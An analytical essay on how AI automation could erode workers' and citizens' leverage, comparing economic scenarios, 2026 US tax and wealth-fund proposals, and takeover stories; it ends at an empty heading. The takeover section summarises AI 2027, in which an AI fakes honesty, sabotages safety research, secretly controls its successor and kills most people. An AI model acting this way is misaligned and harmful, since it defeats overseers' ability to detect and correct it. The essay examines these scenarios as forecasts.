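In 2000, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Promising the poor more money was not enough, since the elites could break the promise once the threat had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the concession hard to withdraw. On this account, people's leverage comes from their ability to revolt as well as from their work.

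A simplified version of the idea shows how AI could push in both directions. Suppose the rich receive a share θ of national income, a revolt destroys a share μ of it, and the revolt succeeds with probability *p*. If successful rebels take everything that remains and failed ones are left with nothing, revolt pays when

*p*(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

If the rich receive half of all income and a revolt would destroy a fifth of it, revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If automation raises the share of the rich to 90%, that threshold falls to 12.5%, so replacing workers makes revolt more tempting. But if surveillance and armed drones cut the chance of success to 5%, revolt is worthwhile only when the rich receive more than 96%. Real revolts also depend on anger and courage, and each person has an incentive to let others take the risk, but AI would still make revolt both more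 tempting and less likely to succeed.

Human soldiers and police have limited what governments can do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot treat people too badly if it recruits its police from among them. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, though automated troops might have obeyed, and lawmakers voted down martial law within hours.

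The order in which AI replaces people strongly affects how much leverage citizens keep. In Laine's scenario, capable robots arrive a few years after AI takes over office work. During those years, many people would have little bargaining power at work, but the government would still need people to guard its buildings. That would be the best time to win a lasting concession, such as the PROSPER Act in his story. Once robots can replace large numbers of plumbers, governments could probably use similar machines as guards.

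### Votes, pensions and time

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Cutting off most of the electorate is therefore a poor way for a politician to win the next election, however little tax those people pay. Drago and Laine often describe the state as an investor seeking the best return, which leaves out this incentive. But they also list voting among the reasons governments care about people, so in a democracy their conclusion requires elections to weaken as well.

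Kulveit and colleagues, among others, give several reasons why the vote may not protect people who lose their wages. States compete with one another, so a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and elections may continue while the important decisions are made elsewhere. A government that no longer needs the public to run its army or economy also risks less by ignoring an election result. These are plausible ways for a democracy to fail, but each requires some people to act and others to let them, so losing a wage does not automatically mean losing the vote.

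Pensioners have political power without having jobs. In many rich countries they vote in large numbers, and governments that try to cut their pensions usually suffer politically. Full automation would in effect make almost everyone a pensioner. But today's workers largely fund pensions, and they have an interest in keeping them generous because they expect to retire themselves. The owners of AI companies would pay for everyone else without ever expecting to need the money. Pensioners are also a minority that the rest of the economy can afford to support. They are good evidence that voters can protect people who no longer work, but weaker evidence that voters could do so against a few companies that supplied nearly all the government's revenue.

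The process may also be slow enough for people to stop it. The 2026 Census surveys suggest that AI will take years to spread through American firms, and replacing most of their staff would take longer. Political effects could then lag behind economic ones. Andersen and colleagues measured a change of only 9 points fifteen years after oil production peaked. If democracies eroded at a similar speed, voters would have several elections to respond. But they would have to act before they lost their leverage, while most of them still had jobs and little reason to worry.

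A commenter on Drago and Laine's announcement thought that economic effects were too slow to be the main danger, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely to end popular control and called for different defences. Laine replied that competition between states can have little visible effect for years and then change those states quickly in a crisis, as the world wars did. He added that leaders who can see what is coming can act before competition forces them to. The commenter answered that crises and rapid progress would help coups and propaganda at least as much. The commenter's argument about which danger comes first is stronger, but Laine is surely right that a coup is easier in a country that can run without its people.

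The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out politics. In both, harmful changes reinforce one another and societies slide into disaster without serious opposition, though strikes, movements and conflicts have often changed how people used a technology. He attributes this omission to a style of theory that describes society as a set of systems and neglects the groups that fight over them.

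People also respond to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The scenarios could contribute, since millions of people read Citrini's memo and some may vote or organise differently because of it.

This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the conflict could still end badly. A frightened public might elect a government that protects jobs, or one that uses the emergency to take control of both the AI companies and the press. Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer to Jedlička, since they argue that the means of resistance weaken while people are still deciding whether to resist.

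### What early evidence would look like

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and say the intelligence curse is taking hold when the mix begins to look like that of oil states. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. By comparison, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

By the end of 2026, AI could hardly have caused a visible rise in the share of government revenue that comes from companies. Korinek and colleagues' estimate of how much work AI did suggests that it had moved at most about one percentage point of national income from wages to profits. If governments tax those profits at 25% and collect a third of national income in total, the company share of revenue would rise by less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of tax reforms and good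 years for business. Even the ten-point shift in Citrini's memo would raise the share only from 11.5% to about 19%. The government would still depend mostly on taxing people, so the crash in the memo could come years before the intelligence curse.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a wider set of measures. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Political measures would cover AI's role in courts, policing and lawmaking, and whether laws were becoming too complicated for people to follow. A rise in these measures would show that people were doing less, but it would not prove that they had lost influence, since a minister who uses AI to draft a law can still refuse to sign it. It would be stronger evidence of lost influence if governments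 and firms stopped giving way when people objected.

Companies may already be investing less in some people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop developing human skills before AI can fully replace them, because firms will expect it to do so later. The shortage of jobs for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI could be an early sign of this, if AI is the main cause. Slow pay growth is a possible sign that workers are losing bargaining power. Workers usually win good rises when unemployment is low, but American pay grew unusually slowly in 2026. Hiring was weak partly for other reasons, so one year of slow pay growth is weak evidence.

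The worldwide decline in political freedom is a poor measure of the curse because it began long before AI could do anybody's job. Drago and Laine note that 2024 was the nineteenth consecutive year of decline. A better sign would be a country's income from AI rising while its government spends less on schools and ignores elections or protests that would once have forced it to change course. Taiwan and South Korea may be early places to look, because a few chip makers there earn a large part of the profits from the AI boom. But those companies still need engineers, and as of 2026 both governments still had to win elections.

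## What governments do in the scenarios, and did in 2026

Politicians who have to win elections have a reason to help voters who lose their jobs. Citrini's crash and Laine's closed elite both depend on that help failing. In Citrini's memo, Congress is still arguing after the economy has collapsed. In Laine's scenario, governments act more than once, but the benefits go to people with connections.

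### A state that lives on wages

Citrini's political premise is that job loss would cut US federal tax revenue just when millions more people need benefits. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of that revenue. In the memo's early 2028, receipts are 12% below the official projection. The government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so a 12% shortfall would exceed $600 billion a year.

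The shift from wages to profits explains less than half of this. Suppose the government collects 30 cents in tax on each dollar of wages and 21 cents (the federal corporate rate) on each dollar of profit. Moving ten points of GDP, or $3.2 trillion, from wages to profits would cost it about $290 billion. The slump must account for the rest, and that revenue would return if spending recovered.

In the memo, Congress is considering two bills. The "Transition Economy Act" would make direct payments to displaced workers, funded by government borrowing and a tax on inference, the computing that a trained AI model uses for each task. The more radical "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a permanent claim on the income from AI, something between a state investment fund and a royalty, and would pay dividends to households.

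Citrini's example firm shows why governments would need to borrow as well as tax compute. The firm cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. A 50% tax on AI spending would raise $10 million, a third of the lost wages. A tax just below 100% could raise almost $20 million. At 100%, the firm's costs would be $110 million whether or not it automated, and any higher rate would make the layoffs unprofitable. The tax can therefore replace at most two-thirds of the lost wages while the layoffs still go ahead, and less if firms find cheaper models or run them abroad.

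Neither bill passes. Republicans call the payments Marxism and warn that taxing compute would hand the lead in AI to China. People on the left suspect that the big AI companies will write the tax to suit themselves. Some members of Congress worry about the deficit, while others remember governments cutting spending too early after 2008. A presidential election is also months away. Protesters calling themselves Occupy Silicon Valley blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

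This portrayal of Congress is believable, but the tax argument explains why politicians would quarrel better than it explains why the government could not pay. The United States borrows in its own currency, and falling bond yields in the memo make borrowing cheaper. The loss of wage taxes is a more serious problem if it lasts for decades.

### Politics in Laine's scenario

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, American politicians do very little about jobs before 2028. Early on, the Trump administration tightens controls on chip exports to China and makes it easier to build power stations and data centres. The AI companies rely on the government for grid connections, building permits and relief from chip tariffs, and they want Pentagon contracts, so they usually follow officials' hints. But officials care mostly about cyber attacks and the rivalry with China. Once AI becomes a national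 security issue in either country, its other effects get less attention.

Politicians in Laine's scenario also get a confusing picture of the technology. In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders meet Trump and other senior officials to discuss policy and tell them that Anthropic has built AGI. The officials can't see what is special about it, because models are already too clever for most people to tell apart. OpenAI and Google have also been telling them that AI will spread gradually and help American business. By then it is obvious that the basic social contract will have to change, but no single event forces anyone to start.

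There is little public pressure either. The first people to lose out are young programmers, whom politicians can ignore. More skilled political operators who care about office jobs take over Pause AI, a movement that wants to halt AI development. Recommendation algorithms used to keep people watching by making them angry, but with unlimited AI-made content they can keep people contented instead, by finding what Laine says "makes you a zombie rather than a radical".

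Governments in the story are quicker to regulate AI companions. In 2026, Australia and Canada ban under-16s from talking to AIs with voices or human-like avatars, unless the AIs are educational. South Korea bans personalised companions in 2027 because it is worried about its birth rate, and the European Union makes users of companions register.

Politicians respond when voters become frightened about work. In Laine's scenario, the PROSPER Act passes after robots have directly displaced only about 100,000 workers. But in Citrini's June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, or roughly 17 million people, and Congress passes nothing. The difference is partly money, since Laine's economy is growing by 5% a year, and partly timing, since Citrini's memo ends five months before the election.

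In Laine's scenario, elites can therefore become entrenched even when politicians listen to the public, if a popular law goes wrong and nobody repairs it in the following years, after the licence holders have become rich enough to defend their position. A government could have avoided the worst of this by giving every citizen an equal share in a fund that owned the robots, instead of having officials hand out licences.

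In Laine's 2030s, the Chinese Communist Party promises to keep at least a billion Han Chinese in existence. One reader of the story suggested asking now for a similar written guarantee in a democracy, perhaps a constitutional amendment, to cover citizens who are no longer needed. It would be easier to win while those citizens still matter. The reader conceded that later rulers might ignore it, but thought that obedient AIs might enforce a constitution better than the average president does. A country that agreed widely enough to pass such an amendment would probably have less need of it. In the United States, an amendment requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

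### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine want to keep people from needing rescue. Their programme has three parts: avert, diffuse and democratise.

"Avert" means protecting the world against AI-assisted disasters, including cyber attacks and engineered diseases. The proposal also has a political purpose. If a single terrorist could use AI to start a pandemic, people would demand that a government or a few companies control all powerful AI, and whoever controlled it would then have little need of everyone else. Better defences would weaken the case for such concentrated control.

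Diffuse means spreading AI to ordinary people. At first, developers would build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, when AI can do the whole job, each person would have AI that serves their interests, giving everyone some control over part of the economy. Democratise means tying institutions more closely to the public before the incentives of the people who run them change.

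The programme relies on engineers and founders to build the right things, which costs less than a new welfare state and doesn't need a majority in Congress. But it has to work against the competitive pressure that Drago and Laine themselves describe in pyramid replacement, where firms that keep people in the loop lose to firms that don't. For example, a founder can sell tools that help accountants only until a competitor sells a system that does the accounting for less.

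Personal AI has the same weakness as Joe Smith's plumbing robots, because nobody can earn much from something everyone has. People would also need a share of the land, the power stations and the chips. Drago and Laine are more convincing on institutions, since honest courts and fair elections would help under almost any of the scenarios.

### Would Congress wait two years?

Flight, by contrast, expects democracies facing mass displacement to change their tax, spending and regulatory policies enough to offset the worst outcomes. He also argues that regulation would make workers harder to replace, which would slow the displacement.

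That could prevent a lasting slump, but a crash may come first. In the memo, layoffs start in 2026 and Congress is still arguing in June 2028, so the scenario assumes about two years of delay. By then, defaults have spread to the insurers, and payments to households would not undo them. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, Federal Reserve officials have acknowledged that interest rates alone cannot fix structural unemployment caused by AI, so the decision would fall to elected politicians.

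Americans last lost work on that scale in 2020. Congress passed the CARES Act, and Trump signed it, within sixteen days of the World Health Organization declaring Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March. The act, which the Senate approved by 96 votes to none, was worth about $2.2 trillion, or a tenth of GDP. It gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefit, and the first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April. Unemployment rose to nearly 15% that month, yet households' total income went up.

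A response of that size would be enough to offset Citrini's slump. The ten-point fall in the labour share would cut household spending by about 6% of GDP, or $1.9 trillion a year. Replacing that spending would take roughly $2 trillion, close to the cost of the CARES Act. But Congress would have to provide the money every year, whereas the pandemic's worst months were soon over.

Several conditions that made the 2020 relief possible would be missing. In 2020, everyone could see the cause of the job losses, nobody had chosen it, and the government had told people to stay at home. Republicans held the White House and Senate while Democrats held the House, so both parties would have been blamed for doing nothing. Lawmakers could also promise that the help was temporary. AI layoffs would come firm by firm, with each company giving a different explanation, and the companies that gained from them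 would have money to spend on lobbying.

The financial crisis is a closer match. The recession began in December 2007, and Congress approved modest tax rebates in February 2008, which began to reach households in late April. It rescued the banks that October but did not pass the main stimulus, about $790 billion, until February 2009. No House Republican voted for the stimulus, even though unemployment had reached 8.3% and voters had just elected a Democratic president and Congress. Citrini's recession begins around the start of 2027, so a delay until June 2028 would be only slightly longer than the fourteen months the main stimulus took. But a Congress that did nothing in that time, not even approve rebates, would be unusual.

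Copying the policies of 2020 would also do too little for some of the people who matter most in the memo. The $1,200 payments shrank for single people earning over $75,000 and disappeared at $99,000. Citrini's product manager, on $180,000, would have received nothing if the tax office had used her last return. California's ordinary unemployment benefit has long been capped at $450 a week, usually for 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. With the extra $600 a week, she would get $1,050 a week, or about $55,000 a year. That is more than she earns driving for Uber but less than a third of her old salary, so she could still lose her house.

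Events after 2020 matter more for the slower story. The $600 supplement ran out at the end of July 2020. In 2021, Congress paid most parents a monthly allowance, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on the measure that counts such benefits. The Senate let the allowance lapse at the end of the year, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. This popular payment ended after six months even though voters had not lost any power. The pressure to keep it was weaker because jobs were plentiful by then. Even so, the episode suggests that a generous emergency response can coexist with the lasting failure that entrenchment requires.

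### Taxes and public stakes proposed in 2026

Members of Congress began proposing real versions of Citrini's two bills within months of the memo, while unemployment was still low. In late May, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, each called for a tax on AI, as Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports. Warren wanted the money for health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance.

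Casar proposed taxing tokens and spending the revenue on public jobs, modelled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. He argues that revenue from a token tax would grow with AI use and layoffs, even if the AI companies had not yet made a profit. By September the idea was in a bill that would fund work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Spending on jobs instead of payments would also keep people in work, which Drago and Laine care about, though the jobs would last only as long as the government paid for them.

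A token tax would charge the same for a million tokens that help a nurse write notes as for a million that replace a paralegal. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, so developers would have a reason to build models that do more work per token. A tax on what customers pay for AI would avoid that problem, but it would raise less revenue as prices fell.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June, resembles the Shared AI Prosperity Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is openly hostile to the bill but describes it in useful detail. AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year would owe a one-off 50% tax, paid in newly issued shares. Whenever they issued more shares, the government would receive enough of them to keep its stake at half. Each year the fund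 would pay out 5% of its average value, divided equally among everyone in the country.

Sanders values the shares at $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person for 340 million people, paid per year, not per month as in the headline. The $350 billion is under a fifth of the spending lost in Citrini's slump. The fund is too small to protect against a crash, and its payments would fall if AI shares did. It makes more sense as protection against entrenchment, because people would own part of the machines whether or not anyone needed their work.

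Reason objects that taking half of the companies would reduce their value, which is probably right. It also notes that the bill covers many firms, including Nvidia, Dell and Tesla, and would require AI businesses to separate from their parent companies. A commission of seven presidential appointees would cast the government's votes and choose its board members. That would give the public some say, but also give a president who wanted to control the AI companies an easy way to do it. Later politicians can also change what a public fund pays. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give.

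| Measure | Status | Where the money comes from | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition Economy Act | Invented by Citrini, for 2028 | Borrowing and a tax on AI computing | Payments to displaced workers |
| Shared AI Prosperity Act | Invented by Citrini, for 2028 | A public claim on the income from AI | Dividends to households |
| PROSPER Act | Invented by Laine, for 2033 | Government loans | Robots and local licences for some |
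| Token tax bill | Real, September 2026 | A tax on AI tokens | Public jobs in building and care |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Real, June 2026 | Half the shares of AI companies | About $1,000 a year each |

These proposals came from the left of a party that controlled neither house of Congress. But Trump also said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). He had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in 2025, and his government has taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining companies. Economists on both sides warn that a government with a deficit has to borrow to buy shares. Under Sanders's proposal, the government would avoid this by taking the shares without paying, which would lead to lawsuits.

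By the autumn, experts had proposed many other ways to tax AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by who would pay, from data-centre operators and chip importers to employers who automate. The options include an electricity tax on data centres, a windfall tax on profits and equal tax rates for labour and capital. He thinks the AI boom rests partly on tax breaks and contributes little to public revenue. Brookings followed with *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) on 27 October.

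The crash in Citrini's scenario depends on a delay that having drafts ready could shorten. But in 2020 lawmakers agreed on what had gone wrong before they agreed on a bill, and in 2026 they did not agree that many people were losing their jobs to AI. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Official figures would make it harder for Congress to spend two years arguing about whether there was a problem, though the bill itself would not save any jobs.

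### Statements, state law and the midterms

On 13 July, Stanford University's digital economy lab released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence open letter. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel prize winners, along with some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, which could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as big gains in living standards. It asks leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

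The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful over ten years, which is much closer to Laine's timetable than to Citrini's. They don't name a tax, a benefit or a law, which probably helped so many of them agree but doesn't resolve the disputes in Congress. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in a separate statement and called for democratic choices, because relying on the market risked "leaving most citizens behind".

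The Trump administration's main contribution was the National Legislative Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of requests made to Congress in the spring. It asks lawmakers to add AI training to education programmes and speed up permits for AI infrastructure. NCRC, which campaigns for economic mobility, argues in its *Mobility Monitor* that this does too little for displaced workers and could weaken the skills that young people need. Training also doesn't address Citrini's prediction that AI will learn the new jobs as well.

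California went further in September by banning firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a related bill in October 2025. The ban protects a warehouse worker whom an algorithm would otherwise fire for working slowly, but it does not stop a manager from closing a department because AI agents can do its work, or a firm from hiring fewer graduates. Like the human-in-the-loop laws in Laine's 2028, it requires a person to sign the decision, and it may not save any jobs other than that person's.

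The same idea had already come up in the campaign for the November midterms. In April, Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that Democrats should promise to protect jobs by "making sure we have a human in the loop". Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a 5% tax on billionaires and a federally funded network of trade schools. He complained that billionaires were paying for challengers to run against him. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

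Much of the local anger was about data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and water. Communities across the country organised to block them, and some pushed for bans. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building them. Khanna opposed the moratorium but wanted data centre owners to pay for their power and invest in the places where they build. By April, reporters were also asking him about rising violence against data centres.

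These protests could have more effect than the blockade in Citrini's memo. An AI company can keep operating while a crowd blocks its offices, because its models run elsewhere. But it can't easily do without land, water and a grid connection, and local voters have some influence over all three. People who lose bargaining power as workers may therefore still have some as local residents, at least until companies find poorer or more welcoming places to build.

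Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so candidates could not yet point to mass unemployment, and a jobs programme that depends on it would have had no role. The timing after the election is also a problem for Citrini's scenario, because Trump holds the veto until January 2029, seven months after the memo ends. Any new tax on AI before then needs his signature or two-thirds of both houses, so a Democratic Congress could not enact Sanders's bill alone. But Trump could sign a measure that his own party would have rejected from a Democrat, as he did with the 2020 stimulus cheques, and he has already told voters that AI will make them "very rich".

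## How these scenarios differ from stories of AI takeover

In takeover scenarios, AI systems escape human control and seize power, so a public stake in OpenAI or a tax on tokens would no longer help people. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's team. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has a similarly short timetable, and Steven Veld's "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?", which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, is about rival AI systems.

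### A company that automates its own research

Kokotajlo et al.'s *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research, hoping to extend its lead. Early in 2026 the models let it improve its algorithms 50% faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply.

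In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 system, roughly equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. AI gains that judgement over the summer. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

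AI progress as a whole speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. The team attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, as in June 2027, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times the normal speed.

Agent-4's goals differ from the ones OpenBrain wrote down for it. OpenBrain rewarded it mostly for succeeding at hard tasks and could check its honesty only on questions with clear answers, so it learned to look honest. In the story it wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4. Safety researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to the system improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been sabotaging that work.

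Someone leaks their memo to the New York Times in October 2027. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. A Chinese company, helped by a model that Chinese spies stole in February, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each result.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Agent-5 wins people's trust by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs then persuade their governments to replace both systems with a joint successor, which secretly serves the AIs. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories.

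In the "slowdown" ending, the committee hires outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They replace it with models that reason in readable English, and by April 2028 they have a superintelligence that seems to follow the committee's instructions.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a specific story could be.

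### Jobs, share prices and protest

The economy is in the background for most of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI assistants that order food or add up a household budget struggle to find users in mid-2025, while coding agents start to change how programmers work. In reality, programmers did adopt coding agents quickly.

In the entry for late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", but people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30% that year, and 10,000 people join a protest against AI in Washington.

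The jobs entry has held up well against the Stanford payroll study and the low layoff figures. It did better here than Citrini, partly because its claims were more modest. The word "turmoil" would also fit several other outcomes.

The 30% rise in AI 2027 would take the S&P 500 from about 6,850 at the end of 2025 to about 8,900, well above its level in Citrini's boom. The full-year change was not yet known in December. It is easier to judge the scenario's list of winners, which includes Nvidia, OpenBrain and the companies that have integrated AI assistants most successfully. Nvidia's sales did soar, but ServiceNow's shares fell even though it sells AI. Opposition to AI also took a different form from the one in the scenario, with local campaigns against data centres.

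AI 2027 underestimated revenue. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, whereas The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $40 billion. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's graders wrote that revenue was ahead of its forecast, by a wider margin than when they graded it.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and puts progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027. Superintelligence would move from December 2027 to the spring of 2029. This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, but the scenario depends on it rising.

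The scenario's later economic entries cannot be checked yet. In them, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers by July 2027. In August the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market. By October, according to a footnote, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

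That last figure may be right, although it looks low. One widely used estimate is that people could do about 37% of American jobs entirely from home, so AI would be doing about 9% of all jobs. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 12% of the economy's work and unemployment is 4.6%. However, workers in that scenario have until 2030 to adjust, while those in the story have until October 2027.

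### The premises compared

| Premise | *AI 2027* | Citrini's memo | *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | *The Intelligence Curse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence within about a year | Better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2028 | Superhuman researchers in 2028, held back by experiments | Almost all work in time; no dates |
| Diffusion | Modest until mid-2027, then AI directs it | Firms act within one or two budget cycles | Years in offices, robots in the 2030s | Firms shrink in six stages; no dates |
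| Does AI obey? | No in one ending; apparently yes in the other | Yes | Yes, mostly solved by 2027 | Yes |
| Who holds capital | OpenBrain and its investors, under a committee or under the AI | Owners of compute and AI laboratories | People who were already rich or well connected | States and firms that own AI |
| Governments | Race China and merge with the leading company | Argue until at least June 2028 | Do little before 2032, then license robots | Stop investing in people unless institutions hold |
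| Who loses, and when | Junior programmers in 2026; in the race ending, everyone in 2030 | Office workers and lenders, 2027–28 | Beginners from 2026, most people by the late 2030s | Beginners first, then most citizens |

Laine and Kokotajlo's team describe nearly the same speed of AI research in 2026. In Laine's story, Anthropic's internal model makes the company's staff 35% more productive when they start using it, and 60% more productive by the middle of 2026. In the story by Kokotajlo's team, AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. These figures measure different things, but someone watching the companies that year would have struggled to tell the two stories apart.

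The two stories diverge in 2027–28 over what AIs doing research can achieve once they outperform people at short tasks. Both include a shortage of computing power for experiments. In Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the shortage keeps progress manageable, and in the early 2030s AIs are still only about as good as people at long tasks where success is hard to define. One reader questioned this, arguing that people learn to plan over long periods, so AI companies should by then have discovered how to teach it or found a cruder method that works. Another argued that Laine might be right because computing power, which has driven most of the progress in AI, cannot keep growing so fast after 2030, and better algorithms may not make up the difference.

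Diffusion matters much less in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain does not need customers to automate its own research. It keeps its best models to itself, partly because they are dangerous, and the public gets a cheaper version only in July 2027. Superintelligence then speeds up diffusion too. In the race ending, AI-directed factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Laine's manufacturers reach a little over three million a month, but not until 2033. A reader who expected much faster growth thought advanced robot factories could eventually multiply as quickly as grass, while Laine's Martian industry doubles about once a year for decades.

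Governments act most forcefully in the slowdown ending. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and make them sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The five companies' leaders get seats in the new structure. In Citrini's scenario, by comparison, Congress can't agree on a tax. A reader suggested to Laine that companies with robot armies would instead replace the American government. Laine answered that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that there is one government but several competing laboratories.

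In Citrini's scenario, people who have well-paid jobs in 2026 suffer within two years. In Laine's story and in Drago and Laine's essays, the losses start with people who never got a job and take decades to reach everyone else. In the race ending, people do well until they die. Agent-5 handles the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy for it to replace them, and by 2029 they receive a luxurious basic income. Relieving poverty costs little for an AI with an economy growing that fast, and a contented public has no reason to switch it off. If the team is right about how such a system would behave, a crisis like Citrini's would be a sign that no superintelligence was yet in charge.

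### How long AI can do office work without transforming AI research

AI research is office work in which people read papers, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If AI can replace a large share of analysts and product managers, it can probably do much of this too, and the companies that build it will apply it to their own work first. They understand the tools, no regulator prevents it, and they gain a better model than their competitors have. Takeover stories therefore place the automation of AI research before most of the change in the wider economy.

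Economy-centred stories depend on a period when AI can replace office workers but has neither escaped control nor improved so fast that the economy stops mattering. That period must be long enough for wages, spending and politics to react. Citrini's scenario requires it to last from late 2025 until at least June 2028, and Laine's requires more than a decade. In the main timeline of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, which is too soon for a mortgage crisis to develop.

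The team is less certain than the timeline suggests, and thinks the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Five times slower would stretch nine months to almost four years, from March 2027 to the end of 2030, which is long enough for all of Citrini's crisis. A reader could accept the team's account of how AI automates its own research and still expect the layoffs and bad loans to come first.

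Citrini's memo is a hard case for this argument, because it describes the AI of 2028 as smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. By then, OpenBrain's AI has long since taken over the company's research. Citrini's AI has caused an economic crisis, but nobody in the memo worries about who controls it.

The timeline resolves part of the problem. Citrini's recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027, so AI systems weaker than those of 2028 cause it, and the memo ends only a year later. Steady improvement in AI can be enough to sustain the spiral. But AI keeps improving throughout the slump, and the big technology companies keep buying chips. Companies with such capable AI and so much computing power would surely use both for research.

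The word "almost" means that Citrini's AI might still be worse than the few hundred best researchers. In *AI 2027*, that makes little difference. The AI of January 2027 is only as good at choosing experiments as an OpenBrain scientist in the bottom quarter, but it still triples the pace of research because it is excellent at carrying them out. Citrini's 2028 is plausible as written only if AI that is good at most office work speeds up AI research much less than *AI 2027* assumes.

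### Evidence from 2026

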